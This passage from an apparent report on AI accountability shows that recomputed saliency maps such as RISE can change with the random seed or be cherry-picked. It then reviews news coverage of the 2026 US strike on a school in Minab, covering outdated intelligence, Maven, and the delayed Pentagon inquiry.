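Suppose the system did not save the saliency map, and the investigator computes it again with RISE, which relies on random masks. The two-region image from earlier shows what can happen if the random seed is missing. This table gives the classifier's score for each combination and how often two different seeds happen to draw it in six masks:

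| Visible | Score | Draws with seed 1 | Draws with seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither region | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Target only | 0.40 | 1 | 2 |
| Background only | 0.60 | 3 | 1 |
| Both regions | 0.95 | 2 | 2 |

A region's importance is the average score over the masks that left it visible. With seed 1, this gives

target: (0.40 + 2 × 0.95)/3 = 0.77

background: (3 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.95)/5 = 0.74

With seed 2, the target scores 0.68 and the background 0.83. The operator could have seen a map centred on the target, while the investigator gets one centred on the background from the same image and classifier. Real maps use hundreds of masks, which greatly reduces the effect of chance, but they also have many more regions, and those with similar scores can still switch rank.

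A map computed afterwards may also differ from the one the operator saw in ways that are easy to overlook. The archive may hold a compressed copy of the image, and some gradient maps change noticeably after alterations too small to see. Engineers may have updated the classifier since the event. The colour scale also matters, because software that always shows the highest score in bright red can make a nearly uniform map look decisive. The safest course is to save the displayed map. If the operator saw no map, one computed afterwards may help to explain the classifier's answer, but it can't explain why the operator accepted it.

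A later map can also become a justification. Suppose that each of the nine saliency methods in Bauer and colleagues' comparison had a 20% chance of highlighting the vehicle regardless of what the classifier had used. If those chances were independent, at least one method would highlight the vehicle with probability

1 − 0.8⁹ ≈ 87%.

Real methods are related, so the true figure would probably be lower, but a supplier defending its classifier could still try several methods and present the most convincing map, and a critic could present the worst. Written reasons requested from a vision-language model months later have a similar weakness.

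Investigators can reduce this risk by choosing the method and settings before they see any maps, and by publishing every result. They should also apply the same procedure to similar images that the classifier labelled correctly. If those maps look the same as the map for the misclassified image, that map doesn't identify the cause of the error. Editing the original image and rerunning the saved classifier would be a better test, if the edit is realistic.

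### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at least one US missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. More than 150 people died, including 123 children, according to the Russian newspaper Ведомости (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting on the Pentagon's inquiry. The published evidence does not establish that AI caused the strike. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other software were to blame. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Bloomberg's September account lists overreliance on AI as one cause, along with outdated intelligence and satellite images.

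The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives more detail from the US reporting in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Years earlier, intelligence staff had identified the site as military. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. A US analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence.

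None of these accounts describes an image classifier mislabelling the school, so a heat map would probably not have helped, but showing the date and source of the information might have. Officers reportedly created the target coordinates without checking that the data was current, according to Just Security, and Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military. A reviewer can read a line on the screen such as "military site, last confirmed ten years ago" in a second or two and ask for a new image.

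A date alone may not be enough. Showing the age of the information did not help participants in the convoy experiment, who had no rule for using it. A display would probably work better with a fixed rule, such as requiring someone to compare a target with a recent image before anyone can approve it.

Someone investigating such a strike would need to know which version of the data each person saw, whether anyone asked for newer images, and who believed the software was checking for outdated entries. At the time of Semafor's report, it was unclear whether anyone had asked to compare old and new images. Saving the classifier's weights would not preserve any of this information.

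Even good records don't guarantee a public explanation. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck, but more than 120 days later there was still no final accounting. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that the inquiry's report had been nearly finished for months but would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The accounts published by then therefore relied heavily on unnamed officials, some of whom may have had reasons to blame or defend the software.
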